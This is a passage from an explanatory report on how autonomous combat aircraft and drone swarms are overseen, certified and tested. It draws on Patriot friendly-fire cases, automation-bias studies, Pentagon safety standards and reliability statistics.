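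The board called for more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the IFF system repaired and safe corridors set up for returning aircraft. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. An Army briefing went further and advised crews to operate Patriot manually and avoid letting batteries fight alone, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

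The U.S. Army added satellite radio links and better identification software, according to its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Crews also learned to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability justifies. It can make people follow bad advice or fail to act because no alarm has sounded.

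Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias in 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a new targeting system could therefore be worse than no training if it gives operators confidence without teaching them how the system fails.

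Soldiers may differ from the public. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training was the reason, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. They were also surveyed in May 2025, about two years after the public, and AI chatbots had spread widely in between.

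Military training does not always reduce the bias. The Patriot crews of 2003 were fully trained, and their training taught them to trust the computer.

More accurate software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct identifications has little reason to expect the next to be wrong.

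People can also trust a system too little. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that conclusion under extreme stress.

### Approval or veto?

Approval and veto differ most when the operator doesn't act. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 90 of them correct, and the operator misjudges a quarter of those they review, as the trained aircrew did in the French experiment. The table compares an operator who reviews 80% of the proposals in time with one who reviews none.

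| Safeguard | Proposals reviewed | Correct targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 80% | 54 | 2 |
| Veto | 80% | 72 | 4 |
| Approval | None | 0 | 0 |
| Veto | None | 90 | 10 |

When the operator is busy, a veto doubles the number of wrong attacks, because every proposal the operator misses goes ahead. Requiring approval loses 18 correct attacks. That loss may be acceptable when the wrong targets are school buses and the correct ones are parked trucks, but terrible when the correct targets are missiles about to hit a city.

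A veto also relies on sustained monitoring, which people do badly. An Army general described Patriot duty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to watch an automated system for hours and then step in reliably. Requiring approval at least makes the operator act before each attack, although automation bias can make approving a habit.

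Neither safeguard helps much if the operator's picture of the situation is wrong. By the British account, a crew decided to fire at the Tornado, and the Gettysburg's captain decided to fire at the F/A-18s. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the missiles. If so, a pilot in the cockpit made the same kind of mistake three times in one engagement.

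### What to do when the link fails

The safeguards also depend on a radio link, so people have to decide beforehand what a CCA or swarm should do without one, and how long a silence counts as a lost link. If the limit is two seconds, a hill or a sharp turn may trigger the lost-link rule by accident. If it is 30 seconds, a jet flying at 250 metres a second travels 7.5 km before the rule applies.

Returning to base preserves an expensive aircraft, but it lets an enemy with one jammer send a whole formation home. The flight home is also dangerous. The Tornado and both jets that the Gettysburg fired at were returning from missions, and a drone with a failed radio may be unable to identify itself to its own side's air defences.

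Holding, which means circling until the link comes back, works well for short interruptions, but it uses fuel and makes the aircraft an easier target. Drones in a swarm may also have to avoid one another without exchanging messages, for example by circling at different heights assigned before launch.

Drones that continue the mission without attacking preserve part of its value, since they can keep searching and bring back their pictures. However, they risk following old orders into airspace that friendly aircraft have since entered.

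Attacking within limits keeps the most military value and gives the enemy the least reason to jam. Van Diggelen and colleagues list poor communication as one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy. But nobody can call off an attack while contact is lost, and the information behind the engagement limits gets older every minute. A commander could reduce this risk by allowing attacks only during the first two minutes after contact is lost, after which the drones must return home.

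An aircraft that loses its link can follow different rules for flying and firing. A CCA could keep its position beside the F-22 but lock its weapons as soon as the link drops. In a swarm, some drones may receive the operator's signal when others can't, so those in contact should pass on a stop order and the isolated ones should lock their weapons. This would mean giving up some attacks, but it would prevent part of the swarm from continuing after the operator had stopped the rest.

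### Does speed make approval impossible?

US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, suggests that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg News. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

The argument that events move too fast for a person to intervene is strongest for missile defence. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for the Al Hussein. The crew has only part of that time to decide, because the radar has to find the missile and the interceptor has to reach it. That may be enough time to approve one interception, but if ten missiles arrive together and the crew has two minutes, it has an average of 12 seconds per decision.

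The Patriot case shows the risk of requiring approval. After the second shootdown, Patriot units could fire only with specific authorisation from the Air Force, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this was often too slow for ballistic missiles and effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

According to the MIT slides, failing to fire at a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. This is a good argument for automatic fire at ballistic missiles heading for a city, but a weaker one for automatic fire at an apparent threat to the battery alone, which the Tornado seemed to be. Even where people can't approve each shot, they can decide when to switch on the automatic mode and which kinds of target it covers.

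In air combat, it is less clear whether a person can intervene in time. At a closing speed of 600 metres a second, the enemy comes about 6 km nearer while a pilot spends 10.5 seconds on approval. An opponent whose aircraft fire without approval would have a real advantage. The pilot can partly offset this advantage by selecting an enemy formation before it comes into range, but that doesn't help when an unknown aircraft appears at 30 km.

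A person has time to intervene in attacks planned hours ahead. A bridge or an ammunition depot will still be there after a second person has checked the photographs. Even when the target is a parked tank, the attacker can often wait, because a drone can circle while the operator looks again. Waiting uses fuel, exposes the drone to enemy fire for longer and gives the tank a chance to drive away.

Software can free up time for human judgment in planned attacks. Kahn and colleagues write that in the 2026 war against Iran, Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders can use the time saved for more checks or more attacks.

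During that war, a strike hit an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg News. The Pentagon opened an investigation, and Bloomberg doesn't attribute the strike to AI. A school stays in one place, so there is usually time to check for one before a planned attack. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare proposed targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

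## Who approves an autonomous combat aircraft before it is fielded?

Different officials approve different parts of a CCA, and no single certificate clears it for combat. The armed service fields the aircraft when it has the required approvals.

Take the CCA from the first section, which flies with an F-22, carries an AIM-120 missile and runs mission software from one of the competing vendors. In the United States it would go through roughly these checks:

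| Check | Question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | Can this configuration fly safely within its limits? | The Air Force's technical airworthiness authority |
| System safety | Which hazards remain, and who accepts them? | The programme manager or someone more senior, depending on the risk |
| Weapons | Can the jet carry and release this missile safely? | A stores-certification office and a munitions safety board |
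| Software assurance | Did the developers build and check the code carefully enough? | Usually the airworthiness and safety officials, as part of their own decisions |
| Developmental testing | Does the aircraft do what its specification requires? | Test engineers report to the programme manager |
| Operational testing | Can ordinary crews fight with it? | The service's operational testers report, and a Pentagon office oversees selected programmes |

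If the CCA counts as an autonomous weapon, it also needs the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, unless it is exempt. Lawyers examine the weapon separately.

### Permission to fly

The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Process Overview and Terminology* (2021) sets out the steps for airworthiness approval. The programme office and the airworthiness authority, a senior engineer at the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, first agree on a plan. They then list the criteria the design must meet, usually drawn from the Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014). The programme office gathers evidence on each criterion and reports any that the design fails, along with the resulting hazard. Once the appropriate official has accepted the remaining risk, the authority can approve the design. The programme manager then certifies that each aircraft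 matches that design and is fit to fly.

A design that substantially meets its airworthiness criteria can get a military type certificate, typically with only low or medium risks remaining. One that falls short can still get a military flight release. Two aircraft can therefore both have airworthiness approval even though officials accepted much more risk for one than the other.

Airworthiness covers only safe flight within approved limits, not whether the CCA will attack the right target. A CCA that flies safely but shoots down the wrong aircraft can still be airworthy.

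NATO's main standard for large fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft, STANAG 4671, covers aircraft from 150 kg to 20 tonnes and adapts European civil rules for light aeroplanes. Its first edition, from 2009, left out the release of weapons and any flight in which the crew can't predict what the aircraft will do. A CCA combat mission involves both, so a European air force would need other evidence for those parts of the flight.

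### What changes when nobody is on board

Under the American handbook, the risk of losing an aircrew may not apply to an uncrewed aircraft, but risks to other people, property and the environment still do, according to text reproduced by GlobalSpec. A thesis on the handbook, *Tailoring an Airworthiness Document to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, sorts the handbook's criteria into those that are directly relevant to uncrewed aircraft, those that need rewording and those that are irrelevant. Rules for ejection seats are unnecessary, but rules for engines have to stay because an engine failure could cause a crash that harms people or property on the ground.

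The danger depends heavily on where that is. A simple estimate is:

deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × deadly area of a crash × people per square kilometre

As an invented example, suppose a CCA crashes once every 10,000 flight hours and kills everyone in a strip 100 metres long and 20 metres wide, or 0.002 km². Over a desert range with one person per 10 km², the expected rate is 0.0001 × 0.002 × 0.1 deaths per flight hour, or one death in 50 million hours. Over a suburb with 1,000 people per km², it is one death in 5,000 hours. A fleet of 150 aircraft, each flying 200 hours a year, would lose an average of three aircraft a year in either place, and over the suburb it would also kill an average of six people a year.

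If an air force is willing to lose three uncrewed jets, it can approve a less reliable engine as long as it keeps the aircraft away from towns. That arrangement is harder to maintain when the aircraft move to a base near a city or have to cross civil airways to reach an exercise.

A collaborative combat aircraft flies close to crewed aircraft, so a fault that turns it towards the F-22 leading it can kill the pilot, even over empty desert. The parts that keep the two jets apart need much stronger evidence that they work than parts whose failure would destroy only the drone.

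The Air Force has a shorter form for small drones, the *SUAS Airworthiness Assessment Template*, which concentrates on what could cause a loss of control, what safeguards exist and how reliable the vehicle has been. An engineer with delegated authority can approve the assessment. But it covers a make and model of drone for a given project, so approval doesn't by itself show that twenty of them can fly safely as a swarm.

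### The risk matrix

Officials need a common way to compare hazards as different as a fuel leak and a mid-air collision. The Pentagon's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, rates how bad the result would be and how likely it is over an item's life, then combines the two:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
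| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of a risk determines who has to accept it. High risks go to the service's acquisition executive, and serious risks go to the program executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes. The programme manager can accept medium and low risks.

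A collision between the CCA and the F-22 is classed as catastrophic because it could kill the pilot. If engineers rate the probability of a collision as remote, the risk is serious. If they add a minimum distance between the jets and now rate a collision as improbable, the risk drops to medium and the programme manager can approve it. An optimistic estimate of the probability would also move the decision down to the programme manager, who is responsible for the schedule and budget as well.

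The standard classes a loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic, even if nobody is hurt. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, put the target price of a CCA at a quarter to a third of an F-35's, which would be more than $20 million. By the default definitions, losing one in an empty desert is therefore as severe as a death. A programme can get approval for its own definitions, and one that buys aircraft it expects to lose has good reason to ask. It should still assess deaths separately from financial losses, because placing a lower value on the airframe does not justify more risk to people.

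Software doesn't fit the likelihood scale well. Engineers can measure how fast a bolt wears out, but a program may work a million times and then fail whenever a certain combination of inputs occurs. MIL-STD-882E therefore classifies software by how much control it has and how bad a failure could be. Software that can cause a catastrophe with nobody able to intervene gets the strictest analysis and testing. This classification determines how thoroughly developers check for mistakes, but it doesn't give the official an estimate of how often the software will fail.

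The standard also depends on people listing the right hazards. It defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. Shooting down a friendly jet could count as a mishap, but a safety team focused mainly on fires and crashes may leave that hazard to the tacticians, who may assume the safety team has covered it.

### Carrying and firing the missile

An aircraft that is safe to fly may be unsafe with a missile under its wing. The extra weight and drag can make the wing vibrate dangerously, and the missile can strike the aircraft after release. In the US Air Force, the SEEK EAGLE office at Eglin uses calculations, wind tunnels and test flights to certify which weapons an aircraft may carry and the speeds and manoeuvres allowed when releasing them. The Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board separately examines whether the munition could go off by accident.

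The AIM-120 test shots are good evidence that the missile can separate cleanly from both American CCA types under the conditions tested. They are much weaker evidence that it would do so if a CCA's software decided to fire in the middle of a hard turn, because the release limits protect the aircraft only if the software stays within them. The certification also does not cover whether anyone intended to hit the target.

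### Testing, and the office that checks the tests

Developmental testing checks the aircraft against its specification. The Air Force Test Center does this for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and their weapons, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Operational testing comes closest to evaluating the whole system, because it puts the aircraft, its software and its crews through realistic missions.

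The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds rules for systems that use AI. Testers must keep a set of data that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. Otherwise, a developer could tune the software to pass the test without making it better in combat. Testers must also examine how the AI works with its crew and the rest of the system, describe its emergent behaviour, and keep testing after the system enters service.

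But the manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. The Pentagon plans to cover it when test procedures mature. This is a large gap for air combat, because researchers working with the Pentagon's DARPA agency have already used reinforcement learning to train software that flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one. CCA vendors have published little about how much of their software was trained this way.

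The Air Force ordered the aircraft about a year before it plans to choose their primary mission software, so any operational testing before that choice may evaluate software that the aircraft will not use in combat.

The services run most operational tests themselves. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plans for programmes on an oversight list and reports to Congress, which gives lawmakers an assessment from outside the service that wants the weapon. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

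The office had been overseeing more than 200 programmes, or roughly two for each of its 94 people. With 46 people, it would have more than four each, unless it oversaw fewer programmes. The cuts reduced the number of independent people who can notice that a test was too easy, though they didn't ground any test aircraft, and duplicated paperwork can delay a useful weapon. The work was also about to get harder. Two months before the cuts, *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had called for stronger methods of testing AI and autonomy.

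### Software that nobody wrote line by line

Developers of aircraft software usually justify every piece of code by linking it to a written requirement. Under DO-178C, a civil standard that military programmes often use, they also test that the software meets each requirement, and they need more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences.

Suppose a CCA must head for base when its fuel falls to 900 kg. An engineer can point to the lines of code that compare the fuel reading with 900 and test them at 901, 900 and 899. A structural coverage check then shows which code the tests ran. If a branch never ran, either the tests missed something or the branch shouldn't be there.

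A neural network that recognises aircraft has no such lines. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and none of them means "bomber". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that even coverage stops being useful, because every input exercises all of the network's neurons to some degree. Developers could therefore reach 100% coverage with a single test image and still know almost nothing about how the network handles a bomber in fog.

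Under the proposed replacements, much of the evidence would come from the data and training instead of the code. Developers would have to show where their examples came from, whether they represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and how the trained model performs on examples it has never seen. For the bomber in fog, developers would need enough pictures of bombers in fog, which may be hard to collect for Chinese bombers.

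The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a standard for machine learning since 2019. Their August 2025 slides gave June 2026 as the target for publishing it as ARP6983 and ED-324 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

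The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aircraft, is also working towards rules for AI. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, which covers AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March, and the agency had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that for the first time covers reinforcement learning and systems that can work with no person present. In another paper, for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

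Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially keep machine learning out of software whose failure could have the two most severe classes of effect. The US Federal Aviation Administration is starting with individual cases. One is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) reports that Collins also supplied the mission software that flew General Atomics' CCA for more than four hours in February 2026. The comparison is loose, since Collins may have written much of the mission software by conventional means. But civil regulators can wait for better methods, while an air force preparing for war may feel it can't.

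Military guidance has developed faster, but much of it leaves the hard decisions to each programme. Britain's JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI in defence, took effect in November 2024. It calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. A British CCA would still need airworthiness approval under separate military aviation rules.

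The Pentagon published a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and another on autonomous systems that September. The second, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague or untestable, and that software whose workings testers can't inspect may behave in unknown ways in untested situations. It also says that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety towards designers, developers and testers, who must prevent errors before flight that a pilot could otherwise have corrected.

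The guidebook recommends approving a system task by task. A CCA might be approved first to hold formation, then to search an area, and only later to intercept. Jensen's unit already takes a similar approach by treating the software as a student pilot. The guidebook also recommends a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For the CCA, the claim that it will not hit the F-22 might rest on smaller claims about its position sensors, the minimum distance it keeps, and what it does when a sensor fails. An official can then challenge the weakest claim without having to search through large numbers of test reports to find it.

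Programmes do not have to follow this advice. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) places guidebooks below the instructions and manuals that set requirements for programmes. The autonomous-systems guidebook is, in its own words, "not a directive".

### What has to be approved again after an update?

Approvals apply to a particular configuration, but the Air Force wants to change mission software often. Its airworthiness process treats a change to software or to how an aircraft is used as a modification, as it would a new wing. An engineer with delegated authority decides whether the change affects airworthiness and, if so, whether the effect could be significant enough to report.

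Suppose the vendor changes how the CCA plans an intercept so that the aircraft arrives five seconds sooner. If every manoeuvre stays within the limits already approved, the engineer may reasonably decide that the existing flight evidence remains valid. Testers would still want to check that pilots understand what the jet is doing.

In a second update, the vendor teaches the software to recognise a new type of enemy aircraft. The jet flies as before, so the airworthiness engineer may find nothing to examine. Yet this update is more likely to get a friendly pilot killed, because the software may have become worse at distinguishing that aircraft from an F/A-18. Only new recognition tests would detect this. The change may also require another senior autonomy review and legal review.

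Replacing the vendor's program altogether means reviewing nearly everything again. The new software may fly closer to the F-22, fire from different positions and handle a lost link differently. The certified release limits for the missile may still be correct, but someone has to check that the new program keeps to them.

Even moving unchanged software to another aircraft takes work. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, a change to the computer that runs a trained model requires an analysis of which evidence is still valid. Developers may have to compress the model to fit a smaller computer, which can change the model's outputs. The Pentagon's manual tells operational testers to consider the same problem.

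The Air Force hopes that separating flight autonomy from mission autonomy will limit all this. If the flight software rejects any request outside the aircraft's limits, a new mission program can't tear the wings off. But a series of requests that are each within limits can still endanger the aircraft. For example, the mission software might request high speed six times during a chase and leave the jet without enough fuel to get home. The flight software can prevent that only if it was designed to track the fuel needed for the return. New mission software can also combine requests in ways that nobody tried with the old software.

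Faster coding will add to the reviewers' work. A Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 encourages developers to use AI tools, but it requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions and keeps the developers fully accountable for the code (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If the tools let a team write ten times as many changes, the reviewers will have a tenth as much time for each unless the programme hires more of them.

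A safety case could reduce the work, because engineers could trace which claims a change affects and keep the evidence for the rest. How well this works depends on how reliably they identify the affected claims. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose organising assurance around claims partly so that the Pentagon can field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

### The counter-drone memorandum

The Pentagon has already told officials to reuse earlier approvals for systems that stop hostile drones. Hegseth issued a memorandum in late September 2026, which became public at the start of October, to speed up the fielding of these systems. It bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the official release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

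Officials can also grant interim or conditional approvals when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. If an authority hasn't acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, made only modest changes, mostly to which lawyers handle the reviews. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and notify a joint task force of it. Hegseth wrote that "protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions."

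The memorandum doesn't cover CCA, but the reasons for it also apply to them. Drones have been flying over American bases, and soldiers gain nothing if a second safety board spends months rereading the first board's evidence. A slow process can also leave a known fault in service while the correction awaits approval. In a war, an enemy might change its jamming every few weeks, so a CCA update that took six months to approve could be useless by the time it was installed.

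The case against the memorandum is that careful officials may start to approve things they would once have sent back. An official who refuses a request has to write down the reasons and send them to the task force, but the release describes no matching duty for one who approves a request too easily. The release says the memorandum doesn't authorise anyone to compromise the safety of the public or service members, but an official with a doubtful test report and a deadline still has to decide what counts as a compromise.

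Much also depends on how reviewers interpret "same use". If a Patriot battery moved from an empty sky to one as crowded as Iraq's in 2003, a reviewer who compared only its hardware and software would find no change.

When a CCA is updated, it makes sense to reuse earlier evidence about parts the update doesn't change, such as the wing, the engine or a missile rack. Reuse is much harder to justify for target recognition, because a different region, season or opponent can invalidate the old results even if the code is unchanged.

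## Can testing show that a group of autonomous aircraft is safe?

Flight testing can show that an aircraft rarely crashes under the conditions tested, but it can't realistically show that failures are as rare as one in a million flight hours. A group of aircraft also has many more ways to fail than a single aircraft.

### How many failure-free hours are enough?

Suppose a CCA fails at a constant average rate of r times an hour. The chance that it flies T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, testers have to fly long enough that an aircraft failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

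e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ r

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one per million hours would take about 3 million flight hours without a failure. If 150 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year, they would accumulate 30,000 hours a year, so the test would take a century. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 158 years.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures if the rate were worse than claimed. It is not the probability that the aircraft is safe.

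Flight testing can check less demanding targets. To support a claim of at most one crash per 10,000 hours, the fleet needs to fly 30,000 hours without a crash, which would take one year. An aircraft that only just meets the target would have a 5% chance of passing. To have an even chance, it would have to crash no more than about once in 43,000 hours. An air force can use flight hours to decide whether it is losing too many uncrewed jets, but it would want collisions with the crewed fighter to be far rarer than such losses.

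Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made the general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

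They also examined a shortcut in which programmers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The rarest bugs take the longest to appear, so finding the last few would take up most of the testing time.

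Running tests faster than real time helps with some software. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day could meet the same target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, which removes the advantage. Mission software makes some decisions much less often, such as whether to report an aircraft as hostile, so testers could replay many recorded encounters in a day, though someone would still need to know the right answer for each one.

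### Counting what people already know

Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier knowledge. An assessor might have confidence in a program because similar ones have worked well, or because engineers have checked its design mathematically. The assessor rarely knows enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, so conservative Bayesian inference takes the few beliefs the assessor can defend and makes the least favourable assumptions consistent with them.

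For example, the goal might again be one failure per million hours, and the assessor might already believe that the software is probably 100 times better than that. If that belief is wrong, the least favourable assumption is that the software only just misses the goal. The table shows how many failure-free hours would then make the assessor 95% confident that the software meets the goal.

| Earlier confidence that the software is 100 times better than the goal | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
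|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 million | 99 years |
| 90% | 755,000 | 25 years |
| 94% | 195,000 | 6.5 years |

The reduction in testing is large, but most of it comes from the assessor's starting confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warns that when tests produce few or no failures, unsupported starting assumptions risk "dangerously unsound reasoning". A car maker with years of similar vehicles on the road might justify starting with 90% confidence, but it is hard to see how the first program to fly a CCA in combat could.

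*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) later extended the method to records that include some failures, a more realistic case for vehicles than for a nuclear shutdown system.

Both kinds of calculation usually treat tests as independent. But ten flights of the same intercept on the same range in the same weather are closer to one test repeated ten times than to ten independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model cases in which the outcome of one run affects the chance that the next fails. A flight hour provides more evidence when it differs from previous ones in ways that real missions would.

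### When does a simulation count as evidence?

A thousand copies of a simulator running at ten times real speed would complete 3 million simulated hours in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that sufficient testing of a complete system may be feasible where people can have high confidence in a realistic simulation.

That confidence is hard to justify. If the simulator leaves out a fault in the satellite navigation receiver, so do all thousand copies, and 3 million trouble-free simulated hours provide no evidence about that fault.

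*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations with real robots. Five wheeled robots had to collect objects in a mock cloakroom while staying out of an area in front of the fire exit. The researchers ran a simple simulation 1,000 times, a detailed one ten times and the real robots five times. In 200-second runs, at least one robot was in the forbidden area for an average of 46 seconds in the detailed simulation and 73 seconds in reality. More than one robot was in the buffer zone around that area for 11 seconds in the detailed simulation and 44 seconds in reality.

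Both simulations correctly showed that the robots broke the rule. But the detailed one underestimated the crowding by a factor of four, even though it used the same control code as the real robots. Chance may explain some of the gap, since the robots moved partly at random and there were few runs. The researchers said that the gap might narrow over many trials, but that running enough physical tests to find out was too expensive.

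A simulator is most convincing when it predicts the results of flight tests that its builders didn't use to adjust it. It should run the aircraft's actual software and reproduce the errors of the aircraft's sensors. The robots in the simple cloakroom simulation detected every object perfectly, so a simulation like that would be a poor test of drones that have to recognise a tank under trees. The simulator should also include rare situations about as often as they occur in real missions. Even then, matching flights in clear weather is not evidence that the simulator is accurate in fog.

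New research on groups of drones often relies on simulation alone. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (October 2026) describes software that turns one written instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. The drones located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions, which is encouraging for a search tool but would be weak evidence of safety. Even if 255 realistic missions had produced no accidents, the three-over-r rule would support only a claim of less than one accident per 85 missions.

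### New software, old evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that tests can support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software that the claim covers. If the fleet flies 30,000 hours a year and gets a new version every three months, each version flies 7,500 hours. If there are no failures in that time, those hours support a claim of no more than one failure per 2,500 hours. On this strict view, even ten years of safe flying at this rate would not support a stronger claim for the version in use.

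The strict view discards useful information when a change is small. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent Bayesian work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that uses safe operation before a change to argue for safety afterwards. The argument assumes the change was an improvement. Developers nearly always intend an improvement, but fixing one fault can introduce another. In a swarm, a change that improves each drone can still harm the group. For example, if every drone reacts faster to its neighbours, the drones may overcorrect and swerve back and forth.

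The same work describes how operators can limit the risk while evidence builds up. They first use the new version in a few vehicles or under tight restrictions, then relax these limits as it operates without failure. This would suit peacetime training, where a few CCA could fly new software for months before the rest, but an air force at war may have to update all its aircraft at once.

### From one aircraft to twenty

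If each of twenty drones can be in any of five modes (searching, inspecting, waiting for approval, attacking or returning to base), the group has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations of modes. Testing one combination every second would take about 3 million years.

If the drones are interchangeable, testers only need to know how many are in each mode. That leaves 10,626 combinations, which take less than three hours to test at the same speed. But it also matters a great deal whether a drone in attack mode is over an empty field or beside a farmhouse. If each drone can be in any of the twenty cells of the farmland block, the number of combinations rises to 10^40, counting each drone separately. Many of them are harmless or can't occur, but nobody has a simple way to list which ones.

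Designers can make a swarm easier to verify. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that accurate reliability analysis is manageable only if few components interact, and in simple ways. If each drone keeps to its own altitude, for instance, two drones don't have to negotiate when their paths cross. *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* describes British projects that checked the design of each vehicle first, so that they could build on the results when checking the properties of the swarm.

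Safety targets can be stricter for a group than for one aircraft. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) sets targets for a search-and-rescue swarm over thinly populated country of fewer than one uncontrolled crash of a single drone per 10 million hours and fewer than one collision involving several drones per billion hours. By the three-over-r rule, proving by flying that a swarm meets these targets would take 30 million failure-free hours for the first and 3 billion for the second.

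They argue from the swarm's design instead. They calculate that the swarm can meet the first target if a separate safety monitor on each drone catches more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults. Testers could check that figure by deliberately introducing about 3,300 faults, provided the monitor caught them all and the faults resembled those that occur in flight. This is far more practical than 30 million hours of testing, but the argument is still theoretical, with no hardware or flight tests to support it.

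### Errors that happen together

If a swarm makes fifty independent identification decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%.

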